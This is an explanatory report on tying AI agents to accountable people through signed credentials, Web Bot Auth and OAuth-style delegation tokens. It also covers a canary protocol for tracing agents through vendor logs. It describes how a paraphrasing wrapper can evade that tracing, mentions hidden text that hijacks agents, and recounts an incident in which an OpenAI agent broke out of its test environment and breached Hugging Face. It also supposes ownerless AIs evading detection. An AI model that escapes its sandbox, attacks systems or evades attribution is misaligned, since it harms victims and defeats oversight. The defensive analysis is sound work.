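# Binding AI agents to accountable people and organizations instead of to model developers

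## Who can answer for an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, with little supervision. Binding agents to accountable people and organizations means giving each agent a checkable link to whoever it acts for, so that someone answers for what it does. The main alternative is developer gatekeeping, in which a website admits an agent only if the company that makes or hosts its model vouches for it. This excludes self-hosted agents, a large class, because no model vendor sees what they do. The operator of a self-hosted agent runs both the agent software and an open-weight model on machines the operator controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its maker has released its trained parameters.

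According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), agents differ from earlier software in two ways. They deal directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking site, while chatbots deal only with their users, and they can work from vague instructions, which conventional programs can't. Many agents are now in use. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, in which non-human traffic made up more than half of the total and requests from AI agents had grown by over 1,700 percent.

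Businesses have responded to AI agents in different ways. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would restrict them on its platforms. CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reports that Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, while Walmart has partnered with it. Delta lets agents book through a customer's logged-in account and holds the customer responsible, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*.

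### Alice's ticket agent

Suppose Alice downloads an open-weight model, uses it to run an agent on her own server, and tells the agent to buy two concert tickets. When the agent's request reaches the ticket seller's website, what does the seller know about it?

A request from an AI agent contains very little that reliably identifies the agent. Chan and colleagues doubt that internet addresses do so, because they change and several people can share one. The request also includes a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software that sent it, but the sender can put anything there. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. The developers of seven agents published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a site could check. Six agents used strings resembling those of the Chrome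 browser and home or local addresses, so that their traffic looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

That last figure is out of date. *Detectable AI Agent Bots*, a directory from the bot-detection vendor Fingerprint, now marks agents from Amazon, Manus, xAI and several others as signed. It still lists the command-line version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which people run on their own computers, as "unknown", and Alice's home-made agent won't be in any directory.

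A customer could give an agent her account password. The seller would then see a valid login, which is perhaps only slightly better than nothing. A webinar by Indicio, a company that sells identity credentials, described a traveller called Sarah who gives her household assistant her frequent-flyer login. The agent later redeems 120,000 miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account, but the airline can confirm only that the miles are gone.

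Ticket sellers have their own reasons to be suspicious of software. Ticketmaster claims it blocked 8.7 billion bots in April 2025 alone, according to mxdwn's *Ticketmaster Says It Will Block Ticket Resellers From Making Multiple Accounts* (2025). The singer Raye's team checked a sign-up list by hand after touts flooded it with what she called "hundreds of thousands of fake registrations" (LBC, *Viagogo calls for ticket market overhaul after Raye's 'absurd' anti-bot measures*). Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, also face legal pressure from the US Federal Trade Commission, which is suing them partly under a 2016 law against ticket-buying bots. The companies reply that the agency is punishing them for failing to block abuse perfectly, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Live Nation Says FTC Twists BOTS Act To Target Ticketmaster*.

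One of Ticketmaster's defences is to ask some buyers for a live selfie, and a smaller number for a matching photo ID, according to International Business Times' *Ticketmaster May Ask for a Photo ID and Selfie Before Buying Tickets*. Alice, a real fan, would pass, but she set up an agent so that she wouldn't have to sit at the screen. A filter designed to keep out touts' software will probably keep out her agent as well. In a survey cited by PYMNTS's *Concert Fans Put AI in Charge of the Tickets Search*, 45 percent of consumers were also comfortable letting an agent complete a purchase.

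### Who could vouch, and for what

Alice is the agent's principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. The ticket seller is the service, the website, program interface or other agent that decides whether to let Alice's agent in. A credential is a digitally signed statement that an agent can show and a service can check. The issuer is the body that checks some fact, such as Alice's identity, and signs the credential.

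Four parties could in principle make such statements about an agent, and they are in a position to know quite different things.

The model's developer knows how it trained and tested the model. If it also runs the agent on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, it can attest that a request came from its product, but not that the user wanted the request made. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* makes this point about Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol for signing agents' requests, which verifies the provider but not the user's authorization. The developer can attest to even less about Alice's agent, which runs on her own server. It can truthfully say that it released a certain file, but it doesn't know which file is on her server, what she has changed in it, or what she asked the agent to do.

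A hosting company knows what runs on its machines. Amazon's cloud business has previewed a service that gives individual agents verifiable identities, based on information from the system running each one, so that a customer can trace an action to a specific agent. A host can presumably also say which customer pays for the machine. But Alice hosts her own agent, so a hosting statement about it would still rest on her word alone.

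Alice can state that the agent is hers, that she told it to buy two tickets, and that she will answer for it. Only she has first-hand knowledge of the instruction and can make that promise. But the seller cannot simply trust her assurance that the agent is well behaved, because she may sincerely believe it and be wrong. Nor can a stranger rely on her claim to be Alice until an issuer has checked it.

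An independent auditor could test an agent and report how it behaved during the test. Such reports are rare, and they can mislead. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only 3 of the 30 agents they studied. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. One study they cite found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

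For many commercial agents, responsibility is split between companies that can't see each other's work. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's agent builder. HubSpot can't anticipate every way a customer will use an agent, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. Alice's case is simpler because she chose the model, configured the software, runs the machine and gave the order. If the seller wants to hold one party accountable for this purchase, she is the obvious candidate. The practical problem is how a seller that has never dealt with her could know that she exists.

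### What a digital signature proves

Credentials rest on digital signatures. The signer's software generates a pair of keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the software condenses it into a short digest *H(m)* and computes a signature *s* from the digest and the private key. The recipient recomputes *H(m)* from the message and checks it against *s* and the public key. If the check passes, whoever produced *s* had the matching private key, and nobody has altered *m* since. A passing check does not prove who the signer is. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, points out that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States.

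Somebody therefore has to connect the key to a name. An issuer can do this by signing a certificate that contains both Alice's identity and her agent's public key. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which argues for a similar system for agents, notes that web browsers already rely on this arrangement whenever they open a secure connection to a site. The issuer has to check that Alice is who she says she is and that she holds the private key. Without the second check, NIST warns, an unscrupulous person could attach their own name to somebody else's key and claim to be the source of that person's messages.

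The service still has to decide whether it trusts the issuer. According to the *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) from W3C, the web's main standards body, a credential can pass verification and still contain false claims, and whoever receives it must apply their own rules before relying on it.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that agents lack the physical anchor that people have. When a person logs in, the check relies on something they are, have or know, and that person has one body, which nobody can clone. If Alice copied her agent and its private key onto ten servers, however, all ten would produce equally valid signatures. A key also doesn't show what code is using it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) criticizes ordinary key-based authentication for this and for leaving the operator's physical identity unknown.

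### Identity binding

Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding for connecting an agent to somebody the law can reach. They define it as authenticating an identity and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. In Alice's case, an issuer would examine her passport or bank record, then sign a credential tying that record to the key her agent uses. Both parts are necessary, because the ticket seller gets no help from a verified identity that isn't linked to an agent, or from an identified agent that can't be traced to anyone.

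The link can attach to a particular *instance* of an agent, by which Chan and colleagues mean the model running for one user, with its own history and set of tools. This matters a good deal for open-weight models, because thousands of strangers may be running the same model as Alice, and she should answer only for her own instance.

Chan and colleagues compare binding an agent to a person with the way licence plates and registries connect cars to drivers. Most people who see a plate can't tell whose it is, but the police can look it up if the car hits somebody. The researchers stress that an agent can likewise be linked to an identity without making that identity public. An issuer could disclose the name only to authorized parties, say for use in a lawsuit, or could let the agent reveal only that some real person is responsible for it.

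Hadfield and colleagues, reporting on a workshop held in August 2026, propose that an agent's principal register with a third party and that the agent receive a pseudonymous identifier that means little by itself. Depending on the stakes, a service could ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask the registry for more information. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes China's agent-identity layer, which divides the knowledge further, so that one body knows who the person is and another knows which agents belong to the pseudonym.

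Identity data can leak even if it is never published. Chan and colleagues worry about stolen records, doxxing, and whistleblowers who need anonymity, and conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents. Hadfield and colleagues offer a sensible test, which is whether people would have to show ID for the same transaction in ordinary life. They do to open a bank account but not to pay cash, and buying two concert tickets falls somewhere in between.

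The comparison with cars is imperfect. Unlike cars, agents can split into several or merge with one another, and Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that would work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds or for 20 years. A license plate also identifies whoever registered the car, who may not have been driving.

### Four separate questions

Discussions of agent identity tend to conflate four questions: whether something is an agent, whose it is, what it may do, and whether it is safe. Answering one does little to answer the others.

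Knowing that a request comes from an agent depends on detection or disclosure. Disclosure is inconsistent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system is an AI for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Identity binding can establish whose agent it is, but a ticket seller who knows for certain that the agent is Alice's still doesn't know whether she authorized two tickets or twenty.

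The service may also set limits on what an agent can do, whatever the user permits. One of United's objections was that passengers must acknowledge the rules on prohibited items, such as explosives, when they check in, and that a human must do this. The objection would apply even to an agent with valid credentials from a verified passenger.

An agent's safety depends on how it behaves, which is shaped by the model, the software around it, and what it encounters while working, including web pages with hidden text designed to hijack it. Even if Alice is honest, verified and precise in her instructions, her agent may still make a stupid mistake with her money or the seller's stock. Linking the agent to her name gives others someone to pursue afterwards, and perhaps gives her a reason to be careful beforehand.

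Some products report identity, authorization and risk separately. Socure, an identity-verification company, does this in a trust score that it sells as a separate component from agent detection, according to Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026). The risk part draws on the histories of the principal and operator and on signs of impersonation, which is useful to a fraud department but falls short of testing whether the agent itself behaves well.

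### Two claims to test

Three kinds of credential could tie Alice to her agent. Delegated tokens in the style of OAuth, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons, would record that she granted the agent limited authority. Proof of personhood would show that a distinct living human is behind the agent, without necessarily naming her. An agent passport would be a portable, signed record of the agent's identity, key and issuer, and often its owner and permissions.

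The first claim is that such credentials can make open-weight agents acceptable to services without the developer's approval. "Acceptable" here means that the service has a good reason to admit the agent, not just that the agent gets in, since an agent disguised as a Chrome browser also gets in. According to the claim, a verified principal gives the seller such a reason to admit Alice's agent, even when nobody has vouched for the model.

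The second claim is that the same credentials protect against ownerless agents, which no identifiable person or organization currently directs or answers for. Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility that AIs without a human principal could run themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure to evade detection. Such an agent has no one to register it, so any protection would have to come from services refusing agents without credentials, and from issuers and principals keeping valid credentials out of its reach.

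## What a model developer can vouch for, and where that ends

Suppose Alice rents her model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of running it herself. The rest of her agent can stay on her server, but it has to send a request to the vendor's machines whenever it decides what to do next. The vendor logs each request and bills it to Alice's account. If she breaks the usage rules she accepted when she signed up, the vendor can warn her, slow her agent down, or close her account, which stops the agent.

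A model vendor can both find the paying customer and switch off the model, which is more control than anyone else has over someone else's agent. A ticket seller can ban a customer account, but a tout who loses one will open another. The vendor's greater control is the best argument for letting vendors decide which agents should be admitted.

A seller that encounters an unwelcome agent can't tell which vendor to contact. Even if it guessed right, the vendor might have millions of sessions running and not know which one the seller meant.

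### Tracing an agent through a vendor's logs

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to narrow the search. An authorized party plants distinctive signals, called canaries, in content the agent is about to read. If the agent passes that content to a vendor's model, the signal appears in the vendor's logs, next to the customer's account.

Say an agent is flooding the ticket seller's queue, and the seller reports it to an investigator with the authority to make such requests. The protocol then has four steps:

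1. The investigator picks a canary, such as a made-up order reference, and the seller puts it on a page the agent will read.
2. The investigator notes the time at which the agent read the page and asks each participating vendor to search a short window around it. The window has to be wide enough to allow for queues and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each vendor searches what its customers' agents sent to the model during that window. The search runs inside the vendor, so the investigator doesn't see anyone else's sessions.
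4. The vendor ranks the sessions that match. It can act on the list itself, by warning or suspending an account, or give it to the investigator for use in a legal process.

This works best when the investigator can put a canary directly in front of the agent, for instance by replying to its messages. Otherwise the investigator has to guess where the agent will go next and leave canaries there. If the guess is wrong, the investigator finds nothing but doesn't incriminate anyone.

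The made-up order reference is a *lexical* canary, meaning that the vendor looks for an exact string of characters. A random identifier is easy to search for and almost never turns up by accident, but it is easily lost. Many agents summarize a web page before passing it to the model, and a voice agent may mishear a reference number. An operator who wants to hide can also use a small program, which Chocron and colleagues call a wrapper, to paraphrase everything from the web before it reaches the model.

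A *semantic* canary is a property of the content that survives rewording, such as a caller's anger or a web page's reliance on countdown banners. The vendor detects it with a classifier, a small model trained to recognize the property. Many callers are angry, so one property is not enough to identify anyone. The investigator therefore draws a secret set of *k* properties from a longer list of *n*, plants all of them, and asks the vendor for sessions that show at least *m* of the *k*. A higher *m* produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones.

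Chocron and colleagues assume that the operator knows the whole list, *k* and *m*, and lacks only the secret draw. The operator could discard every message that shows *m* or more listed properties, but would lose a lot of ordinary traffic. Alternatively, the wrapper could strip listed properties from every message. To be certain of avoiding a match, it would have to strip *n* − *m* + 1 of them, which is 24 when the list has 28 properties (*n*), the investigator plants 7 (*k*) and a match needs 5 (*m*).

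But an operator may not need to be certain of escaping. A wrapper escapes if it removes at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the planted properties. If those are drawn at random, a wrapper that completely removes 14 of the 28 properties has about an 81 percent chance of removing at least three of the seven planted ones, which is enough to escape. If a match needed three properties instead of five, the chance of escape would drop to about 19 percent, but there would be more false matches. Keeping the draw secret is therefore not enough. Most of the protection has to come from choosing properties that the agent needs for its work, so that removing them makes it worse at its job.

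### How well the tracing works

The researchers tested three kinds of agent. For chat agents, they generated 200,000 synthetic conversations, and for web agents, they planted canaries in 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The third agent, which ran on the small open-weight model Qwen 3.5-9B, attempted 15 hacking exercises on practice servers, each with a hidden string to find. The table's first three rows come from an earlier draft of the paper, and the last row comes from the revised version.

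| Test | Canaries planted / needed for a match | Sessions found, no evasion | Sessions found after rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, lexical | 1 / 1 | about 100% | about 20% | about 0% |
| Chat, semantic | 20 / 7 | about 100% | over 97% | about 1% |
| Web pages, semantic | 5 / 3 | about 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Hacking exercises, semantic | 7 / 5 | 100% | 91% or 56% | 1.9% |

In the last row, the first figure is for a wrapper that knew nothing about the canaries, and the second is for a better-informed one. Making the detector more sensitive raised the lower figure to 84 percent and doubled the false-match rate to 3.8 percent.

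These results are excellent for tracing careless operators, who are probably the majority. An operator whose agent is stuck in a loop has no reason to paraphrase its input, so a single random string is enough to find the account.

The results for determined operators are harder to interpret. In the earlier draft, a wrapper that tried to remove every lexical canary cut the agent's success rate on the exercises from 51 percent to 9 percent. Plain paraphrasing of pages with semantic canaries reduced it only from 42 percent to 31 percent, a drop some operators would accept.

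Even a low false-match rate can flag many innocent customers. If a vendor has 100,000 sessions active in the window, a rate of 1 percent puts about 1,000 innocent customers on the list. The 1.9 percent figure also comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a list for an abuse team to review, and they want vendors to audit every request, which seems like the minimum.

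The time a lexical search takes depends on the number of sessions in the window, growing in proportion to it, and not on the size of the vendor's whole archive. Searching the logs in the tokenized form that models read is about twice as fast as searching ordinary text. The researchers benchmarked collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, far fewer than a big vendor handles, though a vendor can split the work across machines. Semantic canaries need more preparation, because the vendor has to run a classifier over every active session and cache the necessary data until a request arrives.

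The vendor is whoever hosts the model, which may not be the company that trained it. Alice could rent an open-weight model from Fireworks AI or OpenRouter, two services that run such models for customers, and a canary would lead to her account there. If she moved the same model to her own server, only she would have the logs. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can escape the protocol by giving up hosted models entirely, and they leave that case out of scope.

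### The Hugging Face intrusion

A July 2026 incident shows how little a victim can learn about an agent from its traffic. On July 16, Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. An autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reported.

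Hugging Face had much better evidence than most victims would. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, from which staff reconstructed the timeline. They determined that the intruder was automated and that its software appeared to be based on a security research tool. But the log contained nothing that identified an operator, and staff couldn't tell which model the intruder used, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

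OpenAI identified the intruder. According to The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, it was an OpenAI agent that had broken out of its test environment. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* dates OpenAI's account to July 21, five days after the victim's.

This partly supports relying on vendors for attribution. OpenAI, which ran the model, could tell where the agent came from when the company with 17,000 logged events couldn't. But nobody had planted a canary, and OpenAI was both vendor and operator, so anyone asking the vendor to trace the account would have been asking OpenAI to investigate itself. OpenAI did come forward, and an attribution system that depends on vendors has to assume that they will keep doing so when the agent is their own.

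Suppose instead that the intruder had been running on a downloaded model. Hugging Face could have planted canaries and asked every vendor to search for them, and every vendor would have found nothing. Hugging Face couldn't have told from those results whether the model was self-hosted, the wrapper had removed the canaries, or the responsible vendor wasn't taking part, and each of these would require a quite different response.

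### Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

Canaries help after an agent has attracted attention. A service that wants to know who is making a request can check for a signature instead, and the leading proposal for this is Web Bot Auth. Its September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is going through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardizes internet protocols. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

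Whoever runs the agent generates a key pair and publishes the public key at a secure web address. The agent then adds three lines to each request. One holds the signature, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the third gives the address of the key. The website fetches the key from that address and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the site can treat the key's address as the agent's name and allow, limit or block the agent, as sites do with internet addresses today.

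Alice can do this without any involvement from the company that trained her model. If she owns a domain, she puts the key in a standard location on it. If she doesn't, the draft also lets her agent point to a key file elsewhere, so she could use a page on a shared web host.

A valid signature ties the request to Alice's address, but it doesn't prove who she is or that her agent is benign. If a site blocks her address, she could switch to a new one the same day, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. Their protocol is for honest agents that want sites to recognize them on the next visit. A seller seeing Alice's address for the first time learns only that it will be able to recognize that address again.

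The minimum signature covers the name of the website but not the page or the contents of the request, so someone who captured it could attach it to a different order at the same site until it expired. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page and contents, and one that buys tickets should, but the draft doesn't require it. The draft also defines no way to revoke a stolen key. Alice can delete the key from her address, but a site that has saved a copy may keep accepting it until the copy expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's own example.

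Signing suits big vendors better than it suits Alice. A vendor's address can build up a history with thousands of websites, and because all of its customers' agents share the address, it reveals little about any one customer. Because only Alice uses hers, every site her agent visits could recognize it, and the sites could combine their records. Meunier and Major warn against this and advise that a key should stand for a role or a company instead of an individual, but that advice does little to help individuals like Alice.

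They also insist that an unsigned request is not evidence of anything, because most web requests are unsigned. But a ticket seller could ignore that advice and admit only agents signed by a few well-known companies. An open protocol would then have the same result as developer gatekeeping.

### Objections to relying on vendors

Such a policy would affect competition. Alice would have to rent a model from an approved company to buy her tickets, even if the model on her server did the job well and cost less. The approved companies also sell agents, and they would decide which of their rivals' customers stayed in good standing. Amazon, which makes agents and runs a shop, has already blocked Meta's agents.

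Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because the logs that make tracing possible also record what people ask their agents to do. A vendor that can search every active session for an angry caller can also search for other things. Chocron and colleagues recognize the danger of surveillance and of retaliation against people whose agents have done no harm. Their protocol requires no advance registration and keeps the search inside the vendor, which protects customers from the investigator but not from the vendor.

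Some people have good reasons to use a model without involving a vendor. When Hugging Face began to analyse the July intrusion into its systems, it sent the attacker's commands to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they judged only the content and couldn't distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

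The most important objection for open-weight agents is that a developer cannot control a model once people have downloaded it. Users can remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. Z.ai, for example, has no account to close if someone's altered copy of GLM-5.2 misbehaves.

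Defenders of the vendor-based approach can reply that this hardly matters yet, because the most capable agents still run on vendors' models. Chocron and colleagues give two examples of serious attackers who relied on vendors' models despite having their own infrastructure. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator reportedly used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Both left records with a vendor. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also argues that closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar test scores.

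### How far behind open-weight models are

The strength of that reply depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and estimates vary. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. In May 2026 the group measured a lag of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests, which it says is about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are too uncertain for a one-month change to mean much. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch's table, has a plausible range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 has one of 155 to 166.

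The lag seems to be longer in hacking ability, where attribution matters most. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks, but on longer exercises it matched only a closed model from the previous November. The gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier tests. Seven months may be the better guide, because the longer exercises are closer to what an autonomous intruder does. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. By October 2026, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

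So the reply is true today, but each advance stays exclusive to vendors for only a few months. An attacker who needs a vendor's model in January can probably do the same thing on a private server by late summer, with no account and no log. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could already handle many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic its money. And an open-weight model doesn't have to be the best in the world to do damage. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

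Alice's home computer may not be able to run the largest open-weight models. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier within a year. Her model might therefore be about as good as the best one from last autumn, which should be good enough to buy two concert tickets.

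## Delegated credentials: how OAuth-style tokens name both the person and the agent

The model on Alice's server has no vendor to vouch for it, so the ticket seller needs assurance from someone else. Alice could give her agent a signed credential authorizing it to act for her, and an issuer the seller trusts could confirm that the credential comes from a real customer. Most proposals for such credentials build on OAuth 2.0.

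### How ordinary OAuth works

OAuth gives software limited access to an account without giving it the password. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the charter of the group that maintains OAuth, uses the example of a customer who wants a printing website to print private pictures from a photo-sharing site. In outline:

1. The printing company registers its software with the photo site's authorization server, the system that hands out permissions, and receives an identifier.
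2. When the customer asks for prints, the printing site sends her browser to the authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants.
3. She logs in there and approves the list. The printing company never sees her password.
4. The server sends her browser back to the printing site with a one-time code.
5. The printing site trades the code for an access token, a string that stands for the permission she gave.
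6. The printing site attaches the token to each request for a picture. The photo site checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the request.

An eavesdropper who caught the code in step 4 could try to exchange it for a token before the printing site does. To prevent this, the printing site can generate a secret in step 2, send only a hash of it, and reveal the secret itself in step 5.

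Step 1 is a problem for Alice because the ticket seller doesn't know her software and won't register every hobbyist by hand. The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting agents to tools, let any program register itself automatically. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no accountable party behind them. The agent could instead point to a web page that describes it. Alice could put that page on her own domain, but like a Web Bot Auth key there, it wouldn't prove who she is.

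### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that logs in with a user's password impersonates her, and the service can't tell its actions from hers. An access token gives narrower access than a password, but South notes that services often log an agent's request as though the user had made it. Agents that click through websites in a user's browser are worse still, because they bypass any permissions built into the site's API.

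This can go wrong even when everyone is honest. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the user as a doctor and opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that it didn't use all the available information. The doctor overlooks the caveat. If the portal had received information about the agent's limitations, it could have asked a person to look at the video.

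In delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent. The token is usually a JSON Web Token, a short, digitally signed list of labelled statements called claims. The `sub` claim (for "subject") identifies the user and the `act` claim (for "actor") identifies the agent. The seller can tell that agent 42 is acting for Alice, so it can set a different purchase limit for agents, or block agent 42 without locking Alice out of her account.

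Neither claim has to contain a legal name, because `sub` can be a pseudonym that the issuer can trace back to Alice.

### Three tokens for one agent

South and colleagues spread this information over three tokens. They rely on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that identifies the user, and on an OpenID Provider, a company such as Google that runs logins for other sites.

| Token | Contents | Issuer |
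|---|---|---|
| User ID-token | Information about the person, as in an everyday "log in with Google" | The OpenID Provider |
| Agent-ID token | A unique identifier for the agent and, optionally, its capabilities, limitations and relationships to other AI systems | The OpenID Provider, once the user has registered the agent |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, what the agent may do, when the permission ends or where to check for revocation, and optionally an address for logs | The user, who signs it |

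To check an agent, a service verifies the user's signature on the delegation token. It then confirms that the token's references match the user's and agent's ID-tokens, that the provider issued both ID-tokens, and that the request falls within the stated permissions. The references can be hashes, which prevent anyone from attaching one user's permission to somebody else's agent.

Later proposals mostly have a server sign the delegation after the user clicks "approve". A user's own signature is better evidence, because a dishonest or careless server can't produce it. But Alice would then need to keep a signing key somewhere safe. That rules out the obvious place, the server where her agent runs, because an agent that can reach the key can write its own permissions.

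South and colleagues state that their framework also works for agents that people run themselves. The model's developer does not have to take part, because the provider checks Alice's identity, Alice registers the agent, and the agent's owner controls its keys. This supports the claim that a credential can replace the developer's approval.

However, their account of self-hosting mostly describes an organization that uses its own identity system to manage its own agents, so the issuer and the service answer to the same management. Alice and the ticket seller don't, so they need a provider that both of them trust. That provider will know nothing about the agent except what Alice enters in the form, so any limitation listed in her Agent-ID token, such as being unable to process video, is her own claim.

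A provider that handles every login can also see which sites Alice's agent visits and build a profile of her. South and colleagues suggest giving her a different pseudonym at each site, or using W3C's verifiable credentials, which an agent can show to a service directly. Verifiable credentials protect her privacy better but require engineers to rebuild features that OpenID Connect already has, such as revocation and restricting a token to one recipient.

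### Alice's token, from consent to purchase

Suppose Alice types "get me two tickets for Saturday, nothing too expensive". A ticket seller can't enforce "nothing too expensive", so somebody has to turn it into a maximum price.

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks an agent to "add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night", and the agent translates this into items under $50, valid until 23:59. The user never mentioned $50, so in the proposed design the authorization server shows the user the translated version for approval and keeps a signed record of what the screen displayed and what the user clicked. If the user later complains, an investigator can tell whether the instruction was vague, the agent misread it, or the consent screen was misleading.

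South and colleagues recommend the same division of labour, in which a language model drafts the rule, a person approves it, and conventional software enforces it. They don't think natural-language instructions are reliable enough to enforce permissions on their own.

Alice's agent proposes a limit of 150 dollars in total, and she agrees. Her token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://id.example",
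  "sub": "user-7f3a",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-42" },
  "aud": "https://tickets.example",
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791378000,
  "jti": "permission-9c1",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-key" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "ticket_purchase",
    "event": "saturday-concert",
    "max_tickets": 2,
    "max_total": "150.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }]
}
```

The ticket fields are invented, but the rest follows existing conventions. The `iss` claim identifies the issuer and `aud` the only service that should accept the token. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, counted in seconds and 3,600 apart, which is one hour. `jti` is a unique identifier for the token, and `cnf` holds a fingerprint of the agent's public key. The purchase then goes as follows:

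1. The agent sends its proposal to the authorization server.
2. The server asks Alice to log in and shows her the proposal in plain words: up to two tickets for Saturday's concert, at most $150 in total, within the next hour.
3. Alice approves, and the server records her approval and signs the token.
4. The agent finds two seats at $68 each, plus $12 in fees, for a total of $148. It sends the seller the order, the token, and a fresh proof that it holds the private key.
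5. The seller checks the server's signature, the intended recipient, the expiry time and the proof, and compares the order with the limits.
6. The seller charges $148 and logs the sale under both `user-7f3a` and `agent-42`.

If the seats had cost $70 each, the total would have been $152 and the seller should have refused the order, even if the agent had decided that fees don't count. But the limit works only if the seller enforces it, because the token itself can't block a $152 order.

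Step 4 needs the proof because anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. A thief who copied Alice's token could order tickets until it expired. OAuth addresses this with Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). For each request, the agent uses its private key to sign a short statement containing the request's method and web address, and the seller checks the signature against the fingerprint in `cnf`. A thief with only the token can't produce this statement, but one who breaks into Alice's server and takes the key as well can.

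A seller that checks each order separately can also let an agent exceed its limits. If the agent sends two orders for two tickets at the same moment, each order is within the limits, but Alice ends up with four tickets. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for payments in general in *Provable Authority*. Their company, ChainIT, sells a system that reserves part of the budget before issuing a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. The credential contains a hash of the payer, payee, amount and other details, so any later change to them makes it invalid.

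### Who runs the authorization server

In Liu and colleagues' example, the online shop runs its own authorization server, so it decides which agents get tokens. It relies on an outside provider only to identify the user. Their draft also requires each agent to show a signed credential for the running software, which the server uses to judge the agent's identity and trustworthiness. A company can issue such credentials from its own computer systems, but Alice would have to sign her own, and the shop would have to decide whether to accept it.

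Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, is more accommodating. An agent generates its own key pair when it starts, without registering in advance, and the server must not reject an identifier merely because it is new. The server may still require the user to approve a particular agent before issuing any token. So Alice's agent could get a token on its first day without anybody vouching for its software.

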